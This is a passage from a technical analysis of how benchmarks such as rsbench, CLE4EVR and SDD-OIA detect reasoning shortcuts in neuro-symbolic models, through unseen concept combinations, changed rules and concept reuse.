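The last row contains the most misleading case. When both shifts are 5, the network reads 0 to 4 as 5 to 9 and 5 to 9 as 0 to 4. It gets no digit right, but it gives the correct sum for every pair with one digit from each half. Someone who saw 40% accuracy on the new pairs could easily conclude that the network had learned some of the digits.

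At the other extreme, a test containing only the pair 0 + 1 would expose all 35 shortcuts, because the network answers 1 + t + s, which is correct only if both shifts are 0. No number of images of the four blind pairs would expose any of them.

The out-of-distribution set that Marconato and colleagues describe appears to include every unseen pair, even the four blind ones that can't expose a shortcut. Its 5,040 items work out to exactly 60 for each of the 84 pairs. If the items are spread evenly, 480 of them show a blind pair. A tester could drop these items, but it would be better to report them separately, because a model that follows a shortcut should do well on them and badly on the rest. There is no reason to expect the same gap from a model that simply reads unfamiliar pairs poorly.

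An earlier version of the task produced a similar collapse in accuracy. Marconato and colleagues used it in their 2023 work on continual learning, in which a model learns several tasks one after another. They trained the model first on the same four even sums and then on all pairs of odd digits, and tested it on about 4,000 unseen combinations, such as an even digit with an odd one. Without concept labels, accuracy was around 10%. Forgetting may explain some of that loss, because the model learned the two sets of digits at different times.

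### The rsbench scores on MNIST-EvenOdd

Bortolotti and colleagues included MNIST-EvenOdd in rsbench and published in-distribution baseline scores for five kinds of model in 2024. These scores measure how the models behave on the kinds of pairs they trained on, not on new ones.

Two of the models were neuro-symbolic predictors. The concept bottleneck model also predicts concepts, but it uses a learned linear layer rather than rules to turn them into a label. It received concept labels for 100 examples, covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. The other two were a plain neural network and a small network that used image features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. Neither has a concept layer, so the researchers estimated their concepts from their internal activations, which they warn is not always reliable.

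The table also reports concept collapse, which is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of different concept values that occur in the test or in the predictions, and p is how many of them the model predicts at least once. A model that used all ten digits would score 0, and one that used a single digit would score 0.9.

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Concept collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
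| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Plain neural network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Network on CLIP features | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

DeepProbLog shows the pattern of a shortcut most clearly, with nearly perfect sums and almost no correct digits. In most runs, the shortcut it learned must have had both shifts above 0, because half of the digits would have been right if either shift had been 0.

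The collapse score of 0.61 indicates heavy merging, with DeepProbLog using about four of the ten digits on average. The training sums allow even fewer. With t = 2 and s = 3, the network reads every even digit and every odd digit as 2, 4 or 6 and still gets all eight sums right, for a collapse of 0.7.

The remaining rows are harder to interpret. Three of the models had label scores between 0.57 and 0.66, so they did not fit the task well, and poor training could explain much of their low concept scores. Results also depend on the implementation. Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.66 on labels here, but 98.1 out of 100 in the earlier experiments by Marconato and colleagues. The concept bottleneck model's concept score of 0.44 is about what it would get by reading the four labelled digits correctly and the other six wrongly. Under the addition rule, knowing 3 and 4 would determine all ten digits,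 since it forces both shifts to 0, but this model does not use the rule.

### Keeping single digits equally common

A split that changes the combinations usually also changes how often each concept appears. In the training data of MNIST-Half, the digits 1, 3 and 4 each make up about 14% of the images, assuming that every ordered pair is equally common. In the out-of-distribution set they each make up 22%, while 0 and 2 each fall from 29% to 17%. If a network classifies the rarer digits less reliably because it was trained on fewer of them, its accuracy will drop on the new set for a reason unrelated to the combinations.

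MNIST-EvenOdd has the same imbalance. The digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 each occur in one training sum, while the other six each occur in two and are therefore twice as common. In the test set, all ten digits are nearly equally common.

The tester can remove this difference by choosing how many items to take from each unseen pair. For MNIST-Half, a set of 700 items would do it:

- 400 items showing 0 + 2
- 100 items showing 1 + 3
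- 100 items showing 1 + 4
- 100 items showing 3 + 4

Each digit is then exactly as common as in training, but no training combination appears. Both shortcuts give the wrong answer on all four pairs, so a model that followed either one would score zero.

Matching concept frequencies hardly matters for clean images of digits, because uneven frequencies could not plausibly reduce accuracy from over 90% to almost zero. It matters more for street scenes, where a rare concept such as a cyclist may itself be hard to recognise. Matching the frequencies there leaves the new combinations as the main difference between the two test sets.

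### Held-out colours and shapes in CLE4EVR

CLE4EVR applies the same method to rendered three-dimensional objects. In the original version by Marconato and colleagues, each image shows two objects, and the model must decide whether they share a colour, a shape, both or neither. The ten colours and ten shapes are divided among five training tasks, each with two colours and two shapes that no other task uses.

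Suppose a model is trained on two tasks, one containing only red and grey objects and the other only green and blue ones. The model never has to compare colours from different tasks, so it can classify green as red and blue as grey and still answer every training question correctly. A test image with a red object beside a green one exposes the error, because the model reports that their colours match.

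On new combinations of the training objects, DeepProbLog's accuracy was about 25% without concept labels. However, here too the model learned the tasks in sequence and may have forgotten some of what it learned.

The rsbench version by Bortolotti and colleagues instead labels an image positive if at least two objects match in both colour and shape. Its generator lets users choose which objects appear together. If pink rings and grey spheres never share a training image, for instance, the network can merge them without being penalised in training. The obvious way to look for such merges is to put both objects in the same test image. Bortolotti and colleagues also note that a network may mistake blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa, even when it processes each object separately.

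Testers can easily control which concepts appear together in rendered images, but with photographs they have to find suitable scenes. The suite has a generator for every task except BDD-OIA.

### CLEVR-Hans plants a different kind of error

CLEVR-Hans also uses rendered objects and test data that differ from the training data, but it targets a different problem. Bortolotti and colleagues describe it as containing confounders in the input, which are features that happen to occur with the label in training. Suppose a class is defined by a large cube, and every large cube in its training images is grey. A model can then learn to look for grey objects and ignore the cubes, so it gives wrong answers when the colours change in the test.

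In this case the model may recognise "grey", "large" and "cube" correctly, but it has learned the wrong mapping from these concepts to the label. A neuro-symbolic predictor with fixed, correct rules can't make that mistake, because it doesn't learn this step. It can still learn the wrong concepts, even if the training images contain no confounder.

CLEVR-Hans also typically comes with labels for all the concepts. A network trained with these labels has little opportunity to attach the wrong meaning to colours and shapes, which is the problem CLE4EVR is meant to reveal. A drop in accuracy on CLEVR-Hans is therefore evidence that the model has learned a wrong rule, and a good score shows little about whether it would ground its concepts correctly from task labels alone.

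### Shortcuts that no new combination can expose

New combinations can expose only the shortcuts that exist because training left some combinations out. If a shortcut gives the right label on every possible combination, holding some out for testing won't expose it.

CLE4EVR contains a huge number of such shortcuts because its rules depend only on whether colours and shapes match. If a network labels every red object "blue" and every blue object "red", two red objects still match and a red object still differs from a blue one. The same is true of any one-to-one renaming. Ten colours can be renamed in 10! ways and ten shapes in another 10!, so about 13 trillion maps, including the intended one, give the correct answer for every scene.

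Bortolotti and colleagues write that once training includes all colours and shapes, the only shortcuts left in CLE4EVR attribute one object's properties to another, but this overlooks shortcuts that rename the colours or shapes. Renaming also goes undetected in a related puzzle about whether figures share a pattern of colours and shapes, where Marconato and colleagues point out that every permutation of the colours and shapes can reach perfect accuracy.

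A test split of unseen combinations can show that a network has merged red with green, but not that it labels red as "blue". A system that only compares objects will still work with the wrong label, but a person who asks it to find the red object will get the wrong one.

A model that swaps pedestrians and red lights also goes undetected, because its answers are right in all four possible scenes. The shortcuts in the four-bit XOR task go undetected in the same way. The rsbench researchers generated 300 out-of-distribution items for this task, but none can expose a network that flips two of the bits.

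## What does changing the rules reveal?

New combinations can't expose a model that swaps pedestrians and red lights, but new rules can if they treat the two concepts differently. The tester applies the new rules (β′) to the trained extractor's concepts and recomputes the correct label for each test item.

The main advantage of changing the rules is that the images can stay the same. If the tester scores the same photographs under the old and new rules, the extractor predicts the same concepts both times, so unfamiliar images can't explain a gap between the two scores. The gap could still come from chance misreadings that didn't affect the answer under the old rules but do under the new ones.

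The labels do need fresh work. Suppose a model trained on sums of digits now has to say whether each sum is even. A shortcut gets every training sum right, so it also gets the new answer right. The same holds whenever the new label depends only on the old one. If β′(g) = h(β(g)) for some function h, then for every g in the training support

β′(α(g)) = h(β(α(g))) = h(β(g)) = β′(g),

and every such item is blind for every shortcut. A useful new rule must therefore separate some scenes that used to share a label. The old labels can't supply the new answers, so the tester needs concept labels or a person who can answer the new question for each image. For a yes-or-no rule that is one judgement per image, compared with 21 for the full set of concepts in BDD-OIA.

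### The emergency vehicle

The standard example of a rule change is an ambulance that reuses an ordinary car's concept extractor. Marconato and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and still use it in their 2026 survey. In ordinary driving, the ambulance stops for pedestrians and red lights. In an emergency, it may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. The crew knows whether there is an emergency, so the extractor doesn't have to recognise one.

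The table shows the results of applying the emergency rule to three shortcuts that never make a mistake under the ordinary rule. Each scene is written as before, with the pedestrian first and the red light second.

| True scene | Correct action in an emergency | Concepts swapped | Both read as "red light" | Both read as "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | go | go | go |
| (0, 1) | go | stop (wrong) | go | stop (wrong) |
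| (1, 0) | stop | go (wrong) | go (wrong) | stop |
| (1, 1) | stop | stop | go (wrong) | stop |

The swapped model errs on two scenes. It waits at a red light that it could pass, and it drives at a pedestrian when the light is not red. The model that reads both pedestrians and red lights as "red light" also errs on two scenes, driving on each time with someone in the road. The model that reads both as "pedestrian" errs only by stopping needlessly at red lights, which delays the ambulance but doesn't hit anyone.

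Accuracy alone can hide this difference. Suppose 40% of the test scenes are clear, 30% contain only a red light, 20% contain only a pedestrian and 10% contain both. A model that reads both concepts as "red light" chooses the wrong action in the 30% of scenes with a pedestrian, and one that reads both as "pedestrian" does so in the 30% with only a red light. Both models score 70%, but the first dangerously fails to stop, while the second only loses time by stopping needlessly. A tester should count missed stops and needless stops separately and, where the concepts in each scene are known, report scores by scene type. The pattern of errors then identifies which of the three shortcuts the model has learned.

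### What the emergency rule leaves hidden

The table shows only three of the possible shortcuts. To fit the ordinary rule, a joint extractor must map the clear scene to clear, but it can map each of the three "stop" scenes to any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

The emergency rule separates the scene with only a red light from the other two, so a model that passes must identify that scene correctly. It can still map each of (1, 0) and (1, 1) to either one, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps, including the correct one. The test therefore exposes 23 of the 26 shortcuts. The remaining three always detect a pedestrian but may be wrong about whether there is also a red light.

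Adding more types of obstacle lets more errors go undetected. Suppose the vehicle must also stop for cyclists, both in emergencies and in ordinary driving. A model that swaps pedestrians and cyclists still gives the correct action in all eight combinations of pedestrian, cyclist and red light, under both sets of rules. This is because each rule contains the condition "pedestrian or cyclist", which is unchanged by the swap. More emergency scenes wouldn't expose the error. The tester would need a rule that treats the two differently, such as one that lets the vehicle overtake a cyclist but requires it to stop for a pedestrian.

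The published driving benchmarks have the same limitation. According to the *rsbench* website, the ordinary rule in BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA requires a stop for a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle, while the emergency exception applies only to red lights. If stop signs and obstacles still require a stop in an emergency, the "stop" label can't reveal a model that swaps the two concepts. The rules for other actions might, if they treat stop signs and obstacles differently.

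### Why the test uses rendered streets

BDD-OIA seems well suited to a change of rules because its 4,572 test images come with concept annotations. A tester could in principle use these to compute what an ambulance should do in each image, without taking new photographs. But the new labels would inherit any errors in the annotations, which are poor for some concepts. The tester would also be limited to the scenes the dashcams recorded. A street with a red light is ideal for exposing the swap if there is no other reason to stop, but much less useful if it also has a pedestrian and a queue of cars.

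SDD-OIA replaces BDD-OIA's photographs with three-dimensional traffic scenes rendered in Blender, a graphics program. It keeps the 21 concepts, the four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and, by default, the rules. It has 6,820 images for training, 1,464 for validation and 1,464 for ordinary testing. A further 1,000 images form the out-of-distribution set, in which the emergency exception changes the rules for stopping and turning.

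The generator first picks a label, then a set of concepts that yields that label under the rules, and then renders a scene containing those concepts. The developers can therefore decide which labels and concept combinations appear in each part of the dataset, and they know the true concepts of every image.

This procedure can change the mix of scenes along with the rules. Suppose a generator for the simplified driving task picks "stop" and "go" equally often, then chooses evenly among the scenes that fit that label. Under the ordinary rule, only a clear road means "go", so half the images show a clear road and each of the other three scenes makes up one sixth. Under the emergency rule, "go" and "stop" cover two scenes each, so each scene makes up a quarter, and the share of images with a pedestrian rises from one third to one half. To change only the rules, a tester should draw the scenes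 once and label them under both rules.

The SDD-OIA generator records the true concepts, so comparing them directly with the extractor's output would also find any misreading. The emergency test adds a measure of how much those misreadings matter when someone reuses the extractor under other rules. To find hidden misreadings without concept labels, a tester would have to apply the same method to real photographs and pay someone to decide what an ambulance should do in each.

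### Writing the exception correctly

The emergency rule is simple in words, but its published formulas contain errors. *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which introduced rsbench, applies both the original rule and the alternative rule when there is *no* emergency, and the rsbench website repeats the error. Read literally, the two rules conflict at an ordinary red light, and neither applies in an emergency.

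The survey by Marconato and colleagues mistakenly reverses the conditions in its formula, which applies the ordinary rules when the alarm is on and the exception when it is off. The exception itself requires an emergency, so it would never take effect if "alarm" and "emergency" mean the same thing, as they appear to.

A conference poster by Bortolotti and colleagues contains a third version, which adds the exception but keeps the ordinary rule in force during emergencies. An ambulance at a red light with no pedestrians would then have to stop and go at the same time.

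For the simplified task, one line is enough:

stop ⇔ pedestrian ∨ (red light ∧ ¬emergency).

The vehicle stops exactly when there is a pedestrian, or when there is a red light and no emergency. The code that produced the dataset may not contain the printed errors, but the same mistake in an inference layer would ruin a test. DeepProbLog divides the probability equally among the labels that its rules allow. If no rule applied in an emergency, it would give "stop" and "go" 50% each, even with perfect concepts. Before testing any model, a tester can catch such mistakes by feeding the true concepts into the new inference layer and checking that all the resulting labels are correct.

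### Scores under the emergency rules

The 2024 paper tested five kinds of model on SDD-OIA. The table gives their label F1 on the ordinary test set and on the emergency set, and their concept F1.

| Model | Label F1, ordinary | Label F1, emergency | Change | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.72 | −0.10 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.61 |
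| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.47 | −0.46 | 0.44 |
| Network on CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.43 |

All five models did worse under the emergency rules. The concept bottleneck model had the best concept score but the lowest label score on the emergency set, while the model with the worst concept score had the highest label score. At first sight, this suggests that good concepts don't help when the rules change.

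The comparison can't support that conclusion, because only DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks have an inference layer whose rules a tester can replace. The concept bottleneck model uses a linear layer that learned the ordinary rules from examples. Unless someone retrains that layer, a red light will still count towards stopping, however well the model recognises red lights. This model also had the lowest label score on the ordinary test, which means much of its deficit existed before the rules changed.

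The plain network and the CLIP-based network have no place for explicit rules either. The architecture tables in *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* list no input for the emergency status, so it is unclear how any of the models received it. For DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, the researchers could have set the variable to true inside the rules. The simplest explanation for the rest is that the other three models labelled the emergency images as if nothing had changed, and the researchers then compared those answers with the new labels.

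If a model keeps following the ordinary rule after the rules change, its score reveals nothing about grounding. Consider a network that recognises pedestrians and red lights perfectly but still stops for either one in an emergency, when the rule is to stop only for pedestrians. A neuro-symbolic predictor that applies the emergency rule but classifies both as "pedestrian" behaves the same way. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether a model has the wrong concepts or the wrong rule.

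The two networks' scores also suggest that the images themselves became harder. Both networks had learned the ordinary labels well, scoring 0.93 and 0.90. If both had kept following the ordinary rules on equally easy images, their scores should have fallen by about the same amount under the new labels. But the plain network's score fell by 0.46 and the CLIP-based network's by only 0.09. The emergency set consists of 1,000 separate images, and a different mix of scenes could well have lowered the score of a network trained only on SDD-OIA much more than that of a network using CLIP's pretrained features.

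If the CLIP-based network really was following the ordinary rules when it scored highly, those rules must give the correct answer for most labels in the emergency set. Items on which the two sets of rules agree often fail to expose shortcuts. In the simplified task, they don't expose a model that reads both concepts as "pedestrian", and when the road is clear they don't expose any shortcut at all. An overall score across four actions would make shortcuts even harder to detect if the exception changed some actions more often than others. Separate scores for the items whose correct label changed would be more informative.

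This leaves DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, whose scores fell by 0.18 and 0.10. Wrongly grounded concepts are a plausible cause, since both models had concept scores below 0.5. But if the new images were harder, they caused some of the loss. Scoring both models on the same 1,000 images under the ordinary rules would separate the effect of the images from that of the rules. A DeepProbLog score of about 0.80 there would mean that the change of rules caused its whole loss, while a score of 0.62 would mean that the change caused no net loss.

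The concept scores don't explain why Logic Tensor Networks held up better, since their score was slightly lower than DeepProbLog's. This may be because the score is an average over 21 concepts, while the exception depends mainly on red lights and the other reasons to stop. A model's average can therefore be a poor guide to how well it separates red lights from pedestrians. A table of how often each model confused these concepts would be more useful here.

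The two systems can also reach different decisions from identical concept probabilities. Suppose an extractor assigns a 40% probability to a pedestrian and, independently, 40% to a cyclist. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of every combination that requires a stop, which comes to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%, so the vehicle stops. Logic Tensor Networks, as the survey describes them, first choose the most probable combination, which here is no pedestrian and no cyclist, so the vehicle goes. Part of the difference between their scores may therefore come from how they handle uncertainty.

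A fairer test would apply the same new rules to every model that predicts named concepts. For a concept bottleneck model, the tester would discard the learned linear layer and feed the predicted concepts into β′. The same method works for models trained with the semantic loss. The test doesn't apply to a plain network, because it has no named concepts.

### Choosing rules that break the old symmetries

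A good test rule distinguishes between concepts that the training rules treated alike. To find one, the tester first lists the concepts that a model could swap without changing any training label. For the driving rule, these are the reasons to stop, since any one of them is enough. The tester then looks for exceptions that apply to only some of them.

One exception can divide a group of interchangeable concepts into only two parts, so larger groups need several exceptions. Suppose there are eight reasons to stop. Three test rules are enough to tell them apart if the tester numbers the reasons from 0 to 7 in binary and has each rule exempt the reasons with a 1 in a different position. Any two reasons differ in at least one position, so if a model mistakes one for the other, the rule for that position will make it stop or go when it should do the opposite.

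This works only if the test includes scenes with a single reason to stop. When a scene has several, one can hide an error about another. For instance, the swapped model gave the right answer when a pedestrian and a red light appeared together. Street photographs often contain several reasons to stop, so a tester may have to search for simpler scenes or render them.

Three rules can still miss a model that recognises the true reason but also detects one that isn't there. If no rule exempts pedestrians, an imaginary red light beside a pedestrian never affects the action. To catch every such addition, there must be a rule that exempts the true reason but not the imagined one, whichever two reasons these are. Eight reasons require at least five rules. Five are enough if each reason is exempt under a different one of the ten possible pairs of rules, because no pair contains another.

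Some of these rules would make no sense as traffic laws but can still be used to test the extractor. A rule to stop only for red lights, regardless of pedestrians, would be unacceptable on a road, but it tests whether the extractor can tell if the light is red. Together with the emergency rule, it would expose all 26 shortcuts of the simplified task. As with new combinations, the test should use only concepts that appeared in training, so the tester should give the model any additional fact, such as the emergency, directly.

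Knowledge complexity, a measure that the survey by Marconato and colleagues takes from Yang and colleagues (2024), helps to compare candidate rules. It is the number of concept combinations incompatible with a label, averaged over the labels in the data. Its maximum is the number of possible combinations minus one, reached when each label is compatible with only one combination. Any lower value allows shortcuts if the extractor can learn any map.

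The simplified driving task has four combinations, so the maximum score is 3. If all four scenes are equally common, the ordinary rule scores 1.5, because "go" rules out three combinations but "stop" rules out one. If the tester treats the ordinary action and the emergency action as one combined label, the score rises to 2.5. It is still half a point below the maximum because the two scenes with a pedestrian share a label.

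The survey also gives a rule that reaches the maximum. If C₁ and C₂ are the two concepts, each 0 or 1, the label 2C₁ + C₂ takes a different value for each of the four combinations. A test with this rule would expose every shortcut, but the person labelling the images would have to identify both concepts in every one. Other tests take less work because their labels require less information about each image, but each piece of information left out can let some confusion between concepts go undetected.

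## What does reusing the concepts in a new task reveal?

Designers of neuro-symbolic predictors often promise that the learned concepts can be reused in other tasks, and the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues lists this among the main benefits of the approach. A reuse test checks this by taking an extractor trained on one label, attaching rules for a different label, and scoring the new answers. For example, a network that learned digits from their sums might have to give their products, or decide which of two digits is larger. In the earlier ambulance example, the choice was still between stopping and going, but here the task changes. As before, the test exposes a shortcut only if the wrong concepts lead to a wrong answer.

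### Frozen and fine-tuned extractors

The result depends heavily on whether the tester trains the network further on examples of the new task (fine-tuning) before scoring it. If the network's weights stay frozen, the score reflects the grounding it learned in the original task. Fine-tuning changes the network, so the score then reflects concepts that may be better or worse than the original ones.

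Fine-tuning on a new task can correct a wrongly grounded concept. Suppose a driving model mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa, and is then fine-tuned on emergency scenes, where only pedestrians require a stop. Training on its errors pushes it to separate the two concepts, so a good score afterwards doesn't show whether it confused them before.

Training on a new task can also make a grounding worse, as an example in the survey shows. A model that confuses pedestrians with red lights trains on a new task with one more concept, "stop sign", and one more rule, that the vehicle must stop at stop signs. The model can start predicting "red light" for stop signs too. It still predicts every label correctly, but "red light" may now cover pedestrians, red lights and stop signs.

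A high score after fine-tuning can mean that the concepts were grounded correctly from the start, that the new task corrected them, or that they are wrong in a way that works for both tasks. To find out what the original training achieved, researchers should score the frozen extractor before fine-tuning it.

### Sums, comparisons and products

The earlier example from the survey, with training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, shows how much the choice of new task matters. A single network reads each image separately and can output any digit from 0 to 9.

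Let a₂, a₃, a₄ and a₅ be the model's readings of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first sum requires a₄ + a₅ = 9, so a₄ can take ten values, each of which fixes a₅. The second requires a₃ + a₂ = 5, so a₃ can take six values, each of which fixes a₂. In total, 10 × 6 = 60 maps fit the training data, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

Now the tester shows the same two pairs and asks whether the first digit is larger. The correct answer is "no" for (4, 5) and "yes" for (3, 2). To answer "no", the network must read the 4 as a digit from 0 to 4. To answer "yes", it must read the 3 as 3, 4 or 5. Five choices for the 4 and three for the 3 leave 15 maps. One is correct, and the other 14 are shortcuts that still pass. One of these shortcuts reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6.

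Asking for the product is a stricter test, because two numbers with the sum 9 and the product 20 can only be 4 and 5, and two numbers with the sum 5 and the product 6 can only be 2 and 3. But the order in each pair remains open, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps. A network that swaps 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 still gets every sum and product right, so the survey is mistaken in stating that only the intended map does.

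The next table compares several possible tests, all on the same two pairs of images.

| New task | Maps that still fit | Shortcuts exposed, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first digit larger? | 15 | 45 |
| Product | 4 | 56 |
| Product and comparison together | 1 | 59 |
| First digit minus second | 1 | 59 |
| First digit to the power of the second | 1 | 59 |

Subtraction works on its own where multiplication doesn't, because the sum and difference of two numbers determine both numbers and their order. Multiplication, like addition, gives the same result when the digits are swapped. The larger digit and the gap between the digits also stay the same, so a tester could add both of these tasks to the product and still leave the same four maps. A useful new task has to break the symmetries of the old one, however different the two tasks look.

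Combining the digits in new ways can also distinguish the correct concepts from the shortcuts, if the tester picks the right pair. For 2 + 4, the three shortcuts that pass the product test give 7, 7 and 8 instead of 6. But for 3 + 4, the shortcut that swaps both pairs of digits still gives the correct answer, because 2 + 5 is also 7.

Misino, Marra and Sansone (2022) set up an early reuse test with multiplication, subtraction and powers. Their generative model, VAEL, can draw an image to match a label as well as predict a label from an image. They trained it on images of two digits labelled with their sum, then replaced the addition program with one for each new operation, without retraining. To check the drawings for addition, they had a separately trained classifier read the two digits and compared their sum with the label. The same kind of check would work for the other operations.

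VAEL takes in both digits as one image, so a model of this kind could mix up the two positions. Sums and products would not reveal this. Requesting a pair with the difference 3 would, because the model would draw a 2 followed by a 5 instead of a 5 followed by a 2. Powers would usually reveal it too, but not for 2 and 4, since 2⁴ = 4².

### Training on several tasks instead

The tester could also train the network on the new task, which would remove the same shortcuts that testing on it would expose. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues tried this with MNIST-AddMul, a dataset with only three pairs of digits. They trained models to predict the sum, the product or both, and measured the concept F1 score on a scale from 0 to 100.

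| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Sum and product | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

Models trained with the semantic loss scored 99.5 on the sums but identified no digits correctly, which is the clearest evidence that sums alone were not enough to teach the digits. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored only 68.1 and 67.4 on the sums, so poor training may explain part of their low concept scores. When trained only on products, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks both misread one digit every time, although their scores in the table look respectable.

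The experiment supports the theory about training but doesn't test reuse. Marconato and colleagues write that their experiments show shortcut concepts failing when reused for multiplication, but they report results only for separate models trained on each task, not for a model trained on sums and then tested on products. With concept scores of zero, such a model would very probably fail.

As with any split, the new task can no longer serve as a test once the model has trained on it. In the example with four digits, three shortcuts would remain after joint training, and the tester would need a task such as subtraction to find them. There is little evidence so far on harder inputs. The survey lists joint training as effective on digit arithmetic but untried on visual puzzles, rendered objects and BDD-OIA.

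### Learning tasks one after another

In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks and has to reuse its concepts from one task to the next. Marconato and colleagues studied this setting in 2023 and built three benchmarks, one without shortcuts and two with many.

The benchmark without shortcuts, MNAdd-Seq, divides digit addition into nine tasks. The first covers the sums 0 and 1, the second 2 and 3, and so on up to 16 and 17. One network reads both images, so each task determines the meaning of every digit in it. In the task with the sums 8 and 9, for example, 4 + 4 = 8 determines 4. Then 4 + 5 = 9 determines 5, 3 + 5 = 8 determines 3, and the chain continues until it reaches 0 and 9.

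Models can still fail on MNAdd-Seq by forgetting. Zeros disappear from the data once the sums reach 10, and the network gradually stops recognising them. DeepProbLog's final label accuracy, averaged over all nine tasks, was 6.9% when it trained on them in turn with no protection against forgetting, and about 96% when it trained on them all at once.

The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the old model's outputs for the labels and trains the new model to match them. With DER, DeepProbLog reached 68.3%. Replaying labels works fairly well here because the labels determine the digits.

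### How a correct grounding gets lost

In MNAdd-Shortcut, the earlier version of MNIST-EvenOdd, the labels do not determine all the digits. Pairs such as 1 + 1 and 3 + 3 in the second task determine every odd digit, but the four sums in the first task leave six possible readings of the even digits.

Suppose a network has learned the even digits correctly in the first task, with the help of some concept labels. In the second task, the new images show only odd digits, and the network's weights shift to fit them. Replay is meant to preserve how the network reads even digits, but it checks only their sums. If the network starts to read 0 as 5 and 6 as 1, the replayed pair 0 + 6 still adds up to 6, so replay doesn't correct the error.

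Marconato and colleagues found that models trained with the replay methods often read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. They suggest that the error starts with the 4, which looks like a 9 in many people's handwriting, and that the sums then determine the other readings. The second task may also contribute, since all five wrong readings are odd digits, which the network has just been trained on.

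Their method COOL, short for "concept-level continual learning", replays the concepts as well. It works in two steps:

1. A small number of training examples have labels for all their concepts, and the network trains on these directly to get the grounding right.
2. For each stored example, the system also keeps the concept probabilities that the old model predicted. During later tasks, an extra penalty grows as the new model's concept probabilities move away from the stored ones.

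A theorem in the same paper justifies the second step. If the old model did well on the earlier tasks and the concept probabilities on their examples have barely changed, the new model must also do well on those tasks, whatever rules they used. Keeping the labels stable does not give the same guarantee for the concepts.

The table gives results for DeepProbLog on both benchmarks with shortcuts, when 10% of the training examples had concept labels. DER++ is a version of DER that also stores the correct labels. The first two score columns are averages over each benchmark's tasks, and the last is label accuracy on unseen combinations. All scores are percentages.

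| Benchmark | Method | Labels | Concepts | Labels, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Shortcut | DER | 77.5 | 49.5 | 6.8 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | DER++ | 82.1 | 49.4 | 5.0 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | COOL | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| CLE4EVR | DER | 75.1 | 19.2 | 26.1 |
| CLE4EVR | DER++ | 81.3 | 20.1 | 28.4 |
| CLE4EVR | COOL | 85.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

On MNAdd-Shortcut, DER++ scores higher than COOL on the ordinary labels, but COOL scores more than ten times as high as DER++ on the unseen combinations. The unseen combinations test the frozen extractor on the same ten digits, with the same addition rule, in pairs that neither task contained.

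The low scores are close to what the shortcut would produce. A model that reads every odd digit correctly and every even digit wrongly would have a concept accuracy of 50% over the two tasks. The unseen combinations are 50 mixed pairs and 17 pairs of even digits, counting both orders. The shortcut gives the correct sum only for 0 + 8 and 2 + 6, so if all pairs are equally common, the model should score 4 out of 67, or 6.0%. DER and DER++ scored 6.8% and 5.0%.

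COOL's scores also show that the test items are not simply too hard, since DeepProbLog can answer many of them once its concepts are better. However, COOL depends on concept labels. With none, it scored 4.9% on the unseen combinations, no better than the other methods. With labels for 1% of the examples, or about 30 per task, it scored 53.2%.

### Colours that arrive in stages

In CLE4EVR, each of the five tasks introduces two new colours and two new shapes. The ten colours form 45 pairs, and the training data would have to show every pair labelled "different colour" to keep the network from merging any two colours. Each task shows only one pair, so training covers five of the 45. When the network learns green and blue, it can start classifying red as green and grey as blue without getting any replayed image wrong, because it still tells red and grey apart.

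The concept scores of about 20% for DER and DER++ suggest that this happened at every step. A model that gets all the concepts right in the latest of five tasks, and none in the other four, would score exactly 20%.

The out-of-distribution set has 300 images that pair objects from different tasks, such as a red object with a pink one. If the network represents all ten colours as only two, and all ten shapes as only two, colours from different tasks seem to match half the time, and so do shapes. The model then correctly reports that both differ in about a quarter of the images. DER scored 26.1% and DER++ 28.4%.

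The correct label is "different" for every image in this set, so a model that always answered "different" would score 100% without using the image. The ordinary test would expose such a model because it includes matching objects, but the out-of-distribution score alone would not. Adding an image of a red diamond next to a red sphere would help, because its correct label is "same colour" even though the diamond comes from a different task.

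### Sequences and abductive learning

Later work has made it easier to build tests of this kind. *LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates tasks about image sequences from rules about what must happen and when. It comes with six tasks on reasoning about sequences and four on continual learning, using images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. The generated data include detailed annotations, so a tester could compute new labels for the same sequences.

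Rules about time can break symmetries that simpler rules preserve. Suppose a model learns to detect whether a sequence contains trousers or a dress. It can swap the two garments and still answer correctly. If the new task is to decide whether the first trousers come before the first dress, the swap gives the wrong answer for every sequence that contains both.

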